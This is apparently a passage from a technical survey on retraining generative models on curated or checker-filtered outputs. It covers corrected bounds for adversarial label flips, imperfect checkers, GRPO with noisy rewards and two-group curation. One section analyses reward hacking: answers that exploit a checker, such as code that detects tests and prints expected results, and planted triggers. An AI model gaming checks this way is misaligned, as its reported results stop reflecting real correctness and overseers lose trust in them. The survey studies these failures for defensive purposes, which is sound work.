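E_t[e^r] ≥ E_ref[e^r] + φ · (1 − α)/α · [1 − (1 − α)^t] · g

The published lemma has a factor of 1/α instead of the (1 − α)/α given here, because of a mistake in summing the geometric series. The printed factor is twice the correct one with half real data, and ten times the correct one with 90% real data. The lemma also omits the division by the mean of e^r~, an error carried over from the neighbouring lemma on one round.

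These mistakes make the printed bound fail in the two-output example. Suppose the deviating reward equals the true one, so that all selection is honest, but 90% of it is counted as deviating. The covariance is lowest at the start, at 0.266. With α = 0.5, the average of e^r should eventually reach at least 1.65 under the printed bound, but it settles at 1.59. The corrected bound is 1.38, which holds.

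When all selections are reversed, the printed lower bound on the average e^r is 0.64, which is correct but useless because no output has an e^r below 1. The corrected bound is 1.07, and the average settles at 1.11. A better bound can be found without the covariance. Half of the training data has the reference average of 1.17 and the rest cannot average less than 1, so the model's average cannot fall below 1.09.

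Wei and Zhang conclude that with positive covariance the model stays better than the real data. This still holds after the corrections, at least for large pools. They also conclude that with negative covariance the model no longer stays better, so adding real data is not a sufficient defence. The lemma does not show that, because a negative term in the lower bound removes the guarantee of an improvement but does not rule one out. In the loop where a fifth of the selections are reversed, the covariance is negative in every round, and the share of good outputs still rises from 10% to 25%.

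Their experiments support the conclusion better than the lemma does. On CIFAR-10, they mixed images selected under targeted label flips with real images in several proportions. The class proportions moved towards the equal shares of the real data, not towards the classes users preferred. On eight clusters of points with 50% targeted flips, adding a large amount of real data likewise restored all the clusters without favouring those with high reward.

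An ideal loop behaves in the same way. Suppose the selector always keeps the image it ranks higher in each pair, and half of the training data are real. On Wei and Zhang's scale, where aeroplanes score 10 and trucks score 1, selection by users' true preferences would bring the average reward to 7.1, and selection by fully reversed preferences would bring it to 3.9. Without real data, the two loops would end at 10 and 1. The real images alone average 5.5, and both loops end closer to that average as the developer adds more of them. The real images contain no information about which classes users prefer, so they cannot correct a selector that ranks the classes wrongly.

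Wei and Zhang also consider using outlier detection to remove suspicious selections. They warn that this could discard the genuine preferences of minority groups, and they design their targeted flips to avoid detection.

### What the protection costs

The developer's choice of α sets both the possible loss and the possible gain. For the two-output example with large pools, the model settles at these shares of the better output:

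| Reference share α | Honest selection | Rounds without reference data that give the same share | Reversed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit | 0% |
| 0.1 | 85.9% | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 65.2% | 2.8 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 1.6 | 6.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.0% | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 11.6% | 0.2 | 9.4% |

Reference data limit how far selection can move the model, even if retraining never stops. The third column shows this limit. At α = 0.75, where the convergence theorem for pools of four begins to apply, even a loop with large pools never moves the model further than half a round of ordinary selection would.

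Adding reference data looks like a bad tradeoff here because the reference data are poor. Raising their share from 10% to 50% lowers the better output's final share by 51 percentage points if selection is honest and raises it by 5 if selection is reversed. The tradeoff improves with good reference data. If the better output makes up 90% of the reference data and α is 0.5, its share settles at 94% under honest selection and 66% under reversed selection. The developer gives up 6 points of the possible gain in the first case and avoids a fall to zero in the second.

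## 2025 to early 2026: imperfect checkers and correlation that changes during training

Real data cannot correct a selector that ranks outputs wrongly. In mathematics and programming, developers can also get outside information from a checker, a program that accepts or rejects an output by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the generated code against tests. For tasks without such tests, a second language model often does the checking.

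Checkers make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Rule-based checkers usually reject correct answers because of their format or notation. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

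### The odds rule

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a correct output and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the next model learns exactly the distribution of accepted outputs, then

odds of a correct output after the round = odds before the round × a/b

where the odds are the share of correct outputs divided by the share of wrong ones. This is the large-pool update with φ = 1 and the acceptance probability in place of e^r~, so the covariance formula still applies, with correctness in place of e^r.

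Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 9, and accuracy passes 99% in the third round. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the factor is 1.5, and passing 99% takes 12 rounds. At the start, the correlation between being correct and being accepted is 0.8 for the first checker and 0.2 for the second. Accuracy approaches 100% with both checkers, but it would approach 0% with a checker whose b is greater than its a. The sign of the correlation therefore determines whether accuracy rises or falls, and its size affects how fast.

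The size of the correlation is only a rough guide to the loop's speed, however. A lenient checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 and a strict one with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 both start with a correlation of 0.14. The lenient checker needs 40 rounds to reach 99% and the strict one needs 7, because the ratio a/b is 1.125 for the lenient checker and 2 for the strict one. But the strict checker discards 85% of the outputs in the first round, so the developer has to generate many more.

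### One round of checking

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed a single round of this kind. In its theoretical setting, a generator labels each of an unlimited number of examples with one of two classes, a checker discards some of the examples, and a simple classifier trains on the rest. The new classifier is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below a/(a + b), and always wrong if the error rate is above that threshold.

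This threshold is the odds rule in another form, since correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted examples exactly when the generator's error rate is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 90%. If the generator's error rate is 85%, the ideal loop still has 39% errors after one round, but Feng and colleagues' classifier has none, because it cannot reproduce a random mixture of labels and learns the majority label instead.

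Their experiments were less clear-cut. They trained a transformer, the generator, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and 20.2% of its answers were correct to within 1%. New models trained on up to 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator, while using a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. With checkers that also accepted some wrong answers, the new model overtook the generator once a/(a + b) reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues call this close to the generator's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 80%. At 0.65, only about a third of the accepted answers would have been correct. This was plausibly enough because the wrong eigenvalues differ from one another rather than forming a majority for one wrong answer.

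They also tested checkers for news summaries written by Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Its successor, Llama-3, wrote better summaries but was hardly better than random choice at selecting among Llama-2's. It worked better to select the summaries to which Llama-2 gave the highest probability. A checker's skill at the task matters less than whether its decisions correlate with quality among the outputs it checks.

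### Noisy checkers in reinforcement learning

Many language models learn from checkers through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of retraining on accepted outputs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to one problem and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model slightly to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

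Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors in the checker only slow this process down or also change where it ends. For an idealised model they derived an equation for w, the probability of a wrong answer to a given problem:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w² · (1 − w)²

Here η sets the size of the adjustments, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J = a − b. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0. Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of J determines where w ends up, as with the odds rule. w falls to 0 if J is positive and rises to 1 if J is negative.

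To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
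| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. Whether noise affects only the speed remains open, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with large gaps between the rows, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on the eventual accuracy. In their theory, the claim holds only for training without a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, w settles between zero and its starting level, and a smaller positive J leaves it closer to the start, so noise also affects where w settles.

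In the two rows with J = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues think this supports their formula for the late stage of training, in which the error falls as 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer and as 1/t otherwise. But the formula predicts that the error falls faster with the checker that did worse in the experiment.

The equation for dw/dt explains the result better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so learning is initially 2.3 times as fast with only false rejections. The two speeds are equal when the model solves the problem half the time, and above that rate learning is faster with only false acceptances.

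How errors are distributed over answers also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they inverted the test results for every answer in up to 20% of answer groups, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so the true loss could be larger.

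Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its adjustment, so if this happens to 10% of groups, the average adjustment keeps the right direction and 80% of its normal size. Inverting 10% of individual answers also distorts the comparisons within each group. The best score was 0.864 with individual answers inverted (from only two runs), 0.891 with whole groups inverted, and 0.900 without noise.

### Where reinforcement learning differs from retraining

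The lenient checker accepts 90% of correct outputs and 80% of incorrect ones, while the strict checker accepts 20% and 10%. Retraining on accepted outputs takes 40 rounds with the lenient checker and 7 with the strict one. In GRPO, both checkers produce the same first adjustment from 50% accuracy, because J is 0.1 and σ is 0.36 in both cases. Retraining ignores rejected outputs, whereas GRPO lowers their probability, so in GRPO the lenient checker's rare rejections are as informative as the strict checker's rare acceptances.

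Late in training, the error falls geometrically under the odds rule but only as 1/t or 1/t² in Rad and colleagues' equation, because GRPO gets little training signal from groups in which almost every answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning can lose variety among correct answers even when the checker scores them all equally. Retraining keeps such answers in their original proportions, but in Rad and colleagues' model, the correct solution that is most common at the start gradually displaces the others. Solutions with zero probability under the starting model keep zero probability, as in retraining.

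### When wrong answers differ

So far, the checker has accepted every wrong output with the same probability. Suppose now that 50% of a model's outputs are correct, 49.9% are ordinary wrong answers, and 0.1% are exploiting answers. Exploiting answers are wrong but have a feature that makes the checker accept them, such as code that detects the tests and prints the expected results. The checker accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and all exploiting ones. Retraining on accepted outputs gives the following shares.

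| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploiting | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89.8% | 10.0% | 0.20% | 12% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.24% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.59% | 0.14% | 0.27% | 70% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 99.68% | 0.02% | 0.30% | 96% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 99.66% | under 0.01% | 0.34% | over 99% | −0.83 |
| 20 | 98.4% | under 0.01% | 1.6% | 100% | −1.00 |
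| 40 | 88.1% | under 0.01% | 11.9% | 100% | −1.00 |
| 59 | 49.96% | under 0.01% | 50.04% | 100% | −1.00 |
| 100 | 1.3% | under 0.01% | 98.7% | 100% | −1.00 |

The last column gives the correlation between correctness and acceptance probability. It turns negative in round 4, although the three acceptance rates stay the same. At first, nearly all wrong outputs are ordinary ones, which the checker usually rejects. Once those are gone, the remaining wrong outputs are mostly exploiting answers, which the checker accepts more often than correct ones. The correlation turns negative when exploiting answers become more than eight times as common as ordinary wrong ones, because the acceptance rate for exploiting answers is 0.1 above the rate for correct answers, and the rate for ordinary wrong answers is 0.8 below it.

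In the earlier three-output counterexample, the correlation rose towards 1 while the best output disappeared. Here, a developer can detect the problem from the correlation, but only by measuring it again during training and judging correctness independently of the checker. The overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises in every round, from 50% at the start to 90% in round 4 and 95% in round 59.

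Making exploiting answers rarer at the start only delays the decline, unless finite sampling happens to eliminate them. If they start at one in a million, accuracy falls below half in round 125 instead of round 59. Correcting the false rejections works better, because exploiting answers can never grow relative to correct ones if the checker accepts every correct answer. Accuracy then approaches 99.8%. False rejections only slow a loop whose wrong answers are all alike, but here they let exploiting answers grow faster than correct ones.

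### Evidence from exploitable checkers

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that fit this pattern, in which Egashira and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems and deliberately built errors into the checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the models solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The odds rule predicts this, because an exploit dies out when it is accepted less often than correct answers.

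The damage also depended on how often the model used the trigger before training. In an ideal loop, this starting frequency determines only when the exploit takes over, but it can determine whether the exploit takes over at all if the training run is limited in length.

Models also learn exploits that nobody planted. In one study in the review, a language model used as the checker tended to accept answers that began as if to introduce reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

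A checker's error rates can shift without such a collapse. One checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. This result compares different generators rather than one model during training, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a model produces exploitable false acceptances as its training proceeds.

These findings help explain why studies of noisy rewards seem to contradict one another. Plesner and colleagues draw new random errors each time a problem comes up, and note that this does not represent persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that errors in practice are often systematic, and considers wrong reference answers a more persistent problem than faulty checking programs. Wrong reference answers, like the errors of a learned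 reward model, do not average out.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass, so the checker's errors depended on the code. The score was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The checkers differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, and each was used in only one run, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

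### A checker that is slightly wrong about everything

Checkers can also make systematic errors that are not exploits. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a checker whose idea of a good output is off by a fixed amount. They used linear regression, in which the model estimates coefficients from noisy data. The checker has its own coefficients, which the paper calls its knowledge centre. It accepts generated data points that are close enough to what these coefficients predict, and the next model is fitted only to accepted points.

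In a version with one coefficient, the true value is 0, the checker's centre is 0.5, and the first estimate is −2. The model generates values around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1, the checker accepts those between −1 and 2, and their average becomes the next estimate. With unlimited samples, the estimates after the first five rounds are −0.48, 0.00, 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. The second estimate happens to match the true value, but further rounds move the estimate towards 0.5.

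Yi and colleagues' theorem gives this as a general rule. Let D_k be the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the checker's after k rounds. For some constant c below 1, the average of D_k is at most

c^{2k} · (average of D_0) + sampling noise

As the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to the checker's centre. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. A short loop can still help when the checker is biased, because discarding implausible data reduces the random error from a small real dataset. In the example, stopping after any of the first five rounds gives a better estimate than −2.

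The result depends on the restricted model family. In an ideal loop with an unrestricted model and the same fixed limits, every output would lie within the limits after one round, and checking would have no further effect. The regression model always generates noise of the same size around its new estimate, including values the checker will reject, so every round pulls the estimate further towards the centre. Real networks, which also generalise, probably fall between these two cases.

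Yi and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a simulation of 60 rounds. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of its images of each digit that a second network scored as most realistic. The generator's Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With checkers trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued early or declined.

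In a third experiment, which ran for 15 rounds, a small language model improved at summarising news and then levelled off. The checker compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the experiment provides little evidence about biased checkers.

In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models retrained on the same amount of reward-filtered data each round first improved and then got worse. They usually improved more steadily when the amount increased each round. The sampling noise in Yi and colleagues' bound does not explain the decline, because that noise stays below a fixed limit when the number of samples is constant. A biased reward or an accumulation of other training errors could explain it.

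### How far an initial correlation can be trusted

The exploiting answers show that a correlation measured before training can reverse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of such a breakdown. It calls a reward a proxy if that reward correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Here, the base policy is the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. By this definition, the loop in the table becomes reward hacking only in round 59, long after the correlation has reversed.

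Their main theorem limits the damage according to how far the model has moved. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of p_t(x)²/p_0(x) over all outputs, minus 1, so it becomes very large when a rare output becomes common. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ² standard deviations.

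In the table, the initial correlation is 0.997 before rounding. By round 4, χ² is about 1.0, and the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 96.5%. By round 59, χ² is about 250, nearly all of it from answers that exploit the checker, and the guarantee has fallen to 49.96%, which is also the actual accuracy. Even an almost perfect initial correlation does not guarantee any improvement once the model has moved this far.

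Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence, which is the usual penalty in RLHF. Between rounds 4 and 59, the KL divergence from the starting model rises only from 0.7 to 3.1, so a KL penalty grows much less than a √χ² penalty as a rare exploit spreads.

They tested the idea in five simulated settings. In one, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy was average speed, which normally goes with short travel times. A program trained on speed alone blocked a motorway entrance, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The table shows the true reward for this setting, for a simulation of insulin treatment in which the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin, and for a language model trained with RLHF. Higher is better, and the first two rows are in thousands.

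| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Best KL penalty | Best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In all three, optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than leaving the base policy alone, and both penalties prevented this. The difference between the penalties is small. For the language model it is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs with the KL penalty. In the traffic and insulin settings, the best results came from penalising changes in situations and actions together, because a policy can change each decision slightly and still end up in very different situations.

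The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer who has only the proxy cannot identify that strength. The theorem suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − ρ²), but computing it requires ρ, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, at least on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a model could exploit it too under strong enough optimisation.

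## 2026: where a fixed mixture of two rewards ends

Wei and Zhang treat the deviating share of the selections as an attack. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, by Ali Falahati, Mohammad Mohammadi Amiri, Kate Larson and Lukasz Golab (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), uses the same equation for a platform with two groups of users who want different things. Each selection follows one group's reward with probability q and the other's with probability 1 − q. With q = 1 − φ, this is the mixed update of 2025. The four researchers call it pluralistic curation and count it as a success if both groups' favourites survive, but measured by the true reward r, that outcome is drift.

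In the attack model, φ and r~ could change between rounds. Here they stay fixed, so we can work out where the loop ends. The formula for the change in one round was not enough to do that.

### Separate favourites and leakage

The 2026 paper defines a group's basin as the set of outputs whose reward is within ε of that group's maximum. It assumes that the two basins don't overlap and that the starting model gives some probability to each. It also assumes that every round multiplies the probability of any output outside both basins by at most a fixed number below 1. If that number is 0.8, for example, these outputs keep at most about 1% of their original probability after 20 rounds.

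Taken literally, this last assumption is demanding, because while a model still produces mostly bad outputs, selection favors mediocre outputs, which lie outside both basins. But the shrinking only has to begin at some point, so a few early rounds of growth would not change the conclusion.

How the two basins divide the probability depends on what the paper calls leakage. A user who prefers the first basin sometimes keeps an output from the second, because the choice rule never makes the better output certain to win. Let Δ_1 be the gap between the two basins under r, and Δ_2 the gap under r~. The leakage factors are κ_1 = e^{−(Δ_1 − 2ε)} and κ_2 = e^{−(Δ_2 − 2ε)}. The first is the most that an output from the second basin can weigh, relative to one from the first, when r makes the selection. If the share a of the first basin settles at a value between 0 and 1, then in large pools

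(1 − φ − κ_1) / (1 − κ_1) ≤ a ≤ (1 − φ) / (1 − κ_2)

With φ = 0.3 and both leakage factors at 0.05 (a reward gap of about 3), the first basin ends with 68% to 74% of the outputs. As leakage approaches zero, both ends of that range approach 1 − φ, so a group that makes 70% of the selections gets 70% of the outputs.

By the non-collapse result, neither basin can disappear if 1 − φ lies between κ_1 and 1 − κ_2, even if the shares never settle. This condition fails easily when reward gaps are small. A gap of 1 gives leakage factors of 0.37, so the guarantee holds only if each group makes between 37% and 63% of the selections. At this gap, the paper does not establish whether the minority's favourites survive when φ = 0.3.

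### A quantity that rises in every round

For large pools, the limit can be found exactly. The argument that follows, and the thresholds derived from it below, are this report's own calculation. Define

F(p) = (1 − φ) · log E_p[e^r] + φ · log E_p[e^r~]

and let W_t(x) be the factor from the large-pool update for two rewards:

W_t(x) = (1 − φ) · e^r(x) / E_t[e^r] + φ · e^r~(x) / E_t[e^r~]

The next model is the mixture (1 − φ) · s_t + φ · s~_t, where s_t and s~_t are the results of selection by r alone and by r~ alone. Multiplying the update by e^r(x) and adding over all outputs shows that

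E_{t+1}[e^r] / E_t[e^r] = average of W_t(x) over outputs x drawn from s_t

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of this ratio is therefore at least the average of log W_t under s_t. The same holds for r~ and s~_t. Weight the two inequalities by 1 − φ and φ and add them. The left side becomes the change in F, and the right side becomes the average of log W_t under the next model. Since W_t(x) = p_{t+1}(x)/p_t(x), that average is a KL divergence:

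F(p_{t+1}) − F(p_t) ≥ KL(p_{t+1} ‖ p_t)

F rises in every round that changes the model. In the first round of the example below, with φ = 0.3 and 10% good outputs, F rises by 0.057 and the divergence is 0.026.

A rising quantity can still stop short of its maximum. For example, a model that produces only one output never changes, however bad that output is. This cannot happen when the number of possible outputs is finite and the starting model gives each of them some probability, for two reasons. First, an output whose factor is above 1 near the limit gains probability from round to round, so it cannot be vanishing. In the limit, the factor is therefore exactly 1 for every output that remains and at most 1 for every output that has disappeared. Second, F is concave, because the averages inside the logarithms are linear in p and the logarithm bends downwards. The factor W(x) is the slope of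 F in the direction of more probability for x, and a concave function is at its overall maximum when these slopes are 1 for the surviving outputs and at most 1 for the others.

Jensen's inequality also shows that each round reduces KL(p_∞ ‖ p_t), the divergence from the limit to the current model, by at least the remaining gap between F and its maximum. After T rounds, the gap is therefore at most KL(p_∞ ‖ p_0)/T. In the same example, the bound after ten rounds is 0.19 and the actual gap is 0.007, so the bound is as loose as the ones for a single reward.

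The starting model thus affects how long the loop takes, but not the final averages of e^r and e^r~. It can change the final distribution only when several distributions give the same two averages. F does not depend on the correlation. In the three-output counterexample, where the correlation rose towards 1 as the best output disappeared, F is largest at the middle output, so the loop would end there even if the best output had started with 99% of the probability.

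### The same update in portfolio theory

The update is older than generative models. The information theorist Thomas Cover published *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return* in March 1984, according to his *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*.

In portfolio terms, the outputs are stocks and p(x) is the share of an investor's money in stock x. The market has two kinds of day. On the first kind, which has probability 1 − φ, each stock multiplies the money invested in it by e^r(x), and on the second kind by e^r~(x). F(p) is the expected logarithm of the portfolio's growth factor. Cover's algorithm multiplies each stock's share by the expected ratio of that stock's return to the portfolio's return, which is the factor W_t(x). His article also contains the KL divergence bound and a proof of convergence.

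Lee (2026), in *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations*, uses the recursion to find the mixture of topics that best explains the words in a document. The words take the place of the market days, and the optimality conditions again require a slope of 1 for every topic in the best mixture and at most 1 for every topic left out.

An investor puts everything into the stock that does best on ordinary days if the other days are rare enough or the losses on them small enough, and otherwise hedges. In the long run, a minority's favourites survive in the loop under the same conditions that lead the investor to hedge.

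### When the true optimum takes over

Let x\* be the output with the highest true reward. If the model produces only x\*, the average of e^r is e^{r(x\*)} and the average of e^r~ is e^{r~(x\*)}. This model maximises F, and the loop can converge to it, exactly when no other output has a factor above 1. For every alternative x,

(1 − φ) · e^{r(x) − r(x\*)} + φ · e^{r~(x) − r~(x\*)} ≤ 1

An alternative that the deviating group likes no better than x\* always satisfies this, so only outputs that the group prefers to x\* can stop x\* from taking over. The worse such an output is by the true reward, the more strongly the group must prefer it. With φ = 0.2, the group must prefer an output that is worse by 1 by more than 1.26, but a preference of 0.04 is enough for one that is worse by only 0.01. For differences this small, the condition requires x\* to maximise the weighted average (1 − φ) · r +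 φ · r~, as if the platform had used a single blended reward.

Take the two outputs with true rewards 1 and 0 and deviating rewards 0 and 1, for which the correlation is always −1. The condition becomes (1 − φ)/e + φ · e ≤ 1, or φ ≤ 1/(e + 1), which is about 0.269. Up to this share, the loop ends with only good outputs although the two groups disagree completely. Above it, the final share of good outputs is

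((1 − φ) · e − φ) / (e − 1)

until φ reaches 0.731, where the good outputs disappear. The formula gives 93% at φ = 0.3 and 50% at φ = 0.5.

If the two rewards differ by an amount other than 1, the same calculation applies with e raised to that amount. The table shows the final share of good outputs.

| Reward gap | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 90.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 71.6% |
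| 3 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 70.3% | 60.1% |

With mild tastes the majority wins outright, and with strong ones each group's share of the outputs approaches its share of the selections. If the rewards are constant within each basin, the exact limit is

a = (1 − φ)/(1 − κ_2) − φ · κ_1/(1 − κ_1)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1, with κ_1 and κ_2 computed from the gaps alone. The paper's upper bound is the first term, and its lower bound is what remains when κ_2 is set to zero. Each bound thus accounts for one of the two leaks.

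The loop becomes very slow near the threshold. Once nearly all outputs are good, a round of honest selection removes 63% of the remaining bad ones, compared with 16% when φ = 0.2 and 4.5% when φ = 0.25.

The threshold also requires a clear gap between the best output and the others. If outputs vary continuously and both rewards are smooth, with peaks in different places, x\* never takes over, however small φ is. This is because a small step from x\* towards the other peak barely lowers r but immediately raises r~. With r = −x² and r~ = −(x − 1)², the large-pool loop settles around x = φ. For φ = 0.2, the true reward there is 0.04 below its maximum. So when quality varies continuously, some drift seems unavoidable in a mixed loop, but it can be slight.

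### Compromise outputs

The assumption that everything outside the two basins shrinks excludes compromises, outputs that both groups like fairly well. If the example includes a third output with reward c from both groups, then while the two favourites coexist, the average of e^r is (1 − φ)(e + 1) and the average of e^r~ is φ(e + 1). The factor for this compromise is therefore 2e^c/(e + 1), whatever the value of φ, and it exceeds 1 when c is above 0.62. With φ = 0.5, such a compromise replaces both favourites entirely.

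When the groups have stronger tastes, a compromise has to come closer to both ideals. For large reward gaps, the compromise invades only if it lies within log 2 (about 0.69) of both maxima. The researchers acknowledge this problem in their appendix and propose treating such an output as an additional basin. That is a sensible extension, but it means that predicting whether both groups' favourites will survive also requires knowing what else the model can produce.

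### Small pools favour the majority

The calculations so far assume large pools. For a pool of size K, the 2026 paper bounds the error at order √(log K / K), which is too loose to be very informative when K is 2 or 4. In the paper's test with pools of 16 to 1,024, pools of 256 or more gave nearly identical results, while smaller ones improved the reward more slowly.

For two outputs with exactly opposed rewards, the threshold can be calculated for any pool size. The table shows the largest deviating share at which the good output still takes over completely.

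| Reward gap | Pairs | Pools of 4 | Pools of 20 | Large pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 5.6% | 0.7% |

When people choose between two outputs, the majority's favourite always takes over, however strongly the minority feels. Only pairs that contain one output of each kind matter, and the majority's favourite wins more than half of those, whether it is common or rare. In a large pool, members of the minority can find their favourite even when it makes up 1% of the outputs, and choosing it keeps it from disappearing. A platform that shows users two answers and trains on the winners would therefore not get the proportional outcome the paper describes, and the favourite of a minority that makes 40% of the selections would disappear.

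The same table is good news for a developer who regards the minority as attackers. Small pools slow honest selection, as Ferbach and colleagues' results imply, but they also raise the deviating share the loop can tolerate.

### The bargaining reading

In a bargaining model, each party has a fallback, the result it gets if there is no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that represents that party's influence.

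The paper applies this to mixtures of two fixed distributions, one from each basin. A group's fallback is the average reward it would get if the model produced only the other group's favourites. If the first group's favourites make up a share a of the mixture, the weighted product is proportional to a^{1 − φ} · (1 − a)^φ, which is highest at a = 1 − φ. As leakage approaches zero, the loop's final share approaches this value. With more leakage, it can end far from it. For a reward gap of 1 and φ = 0.3, the Nash solution gives the first group's favourites a 70% share, but the loop ends at 93%.

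F allows a more general version, because

e^F = E[e^r]^{1 − φ} · E[e^r~]^φ

is itself a weighted Nash product. The large-pool loop maximises it over everything the starting model can produce, with any amount of leakage and with or without compromise outputs. The price is a less natural measure of what each group wants. A group's gain is now its average exponential reward, and the fallback is zero, which is worse than any actual output.

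The paper's description of the limit as a fair compromise seems too generous. If a fifth of the users have a mild opposite taste (a reward gap of 1), the large-pool loop ends up producing none of their favourites. If those users instead keep their favourite whenever the pool contains it, their favourites end up as 32% of the outputs. Users can therefore gain by exaggerating their preferences. The procedure also gives bargaining weight to anyone who makes selections, so hired saboteurs who make 30% of the selections get the same weight as a genuine minority of 30%.

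### Experiments with mixed rewards

The simplest experiment in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* used points in a plane. Each reward fell with the squared distance from its own centre, and the generator was a mixture of Gaussian clusters, with one cluster for the first ten rounds and two afterwards. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers made 500 selections from a pool of 100 points. With equal weights and the centres far apart, the model kept a cluster near each centre, while selecting by a single reward left only one cluster. When the centres were moved to about 2 apart, the two clusters merged into a compromise. If the rewards enter the choice rule unscaled, maximising F gives a transition at √2, or about 1.4. The two distances are reasonably close for a fitted model with finite samples.

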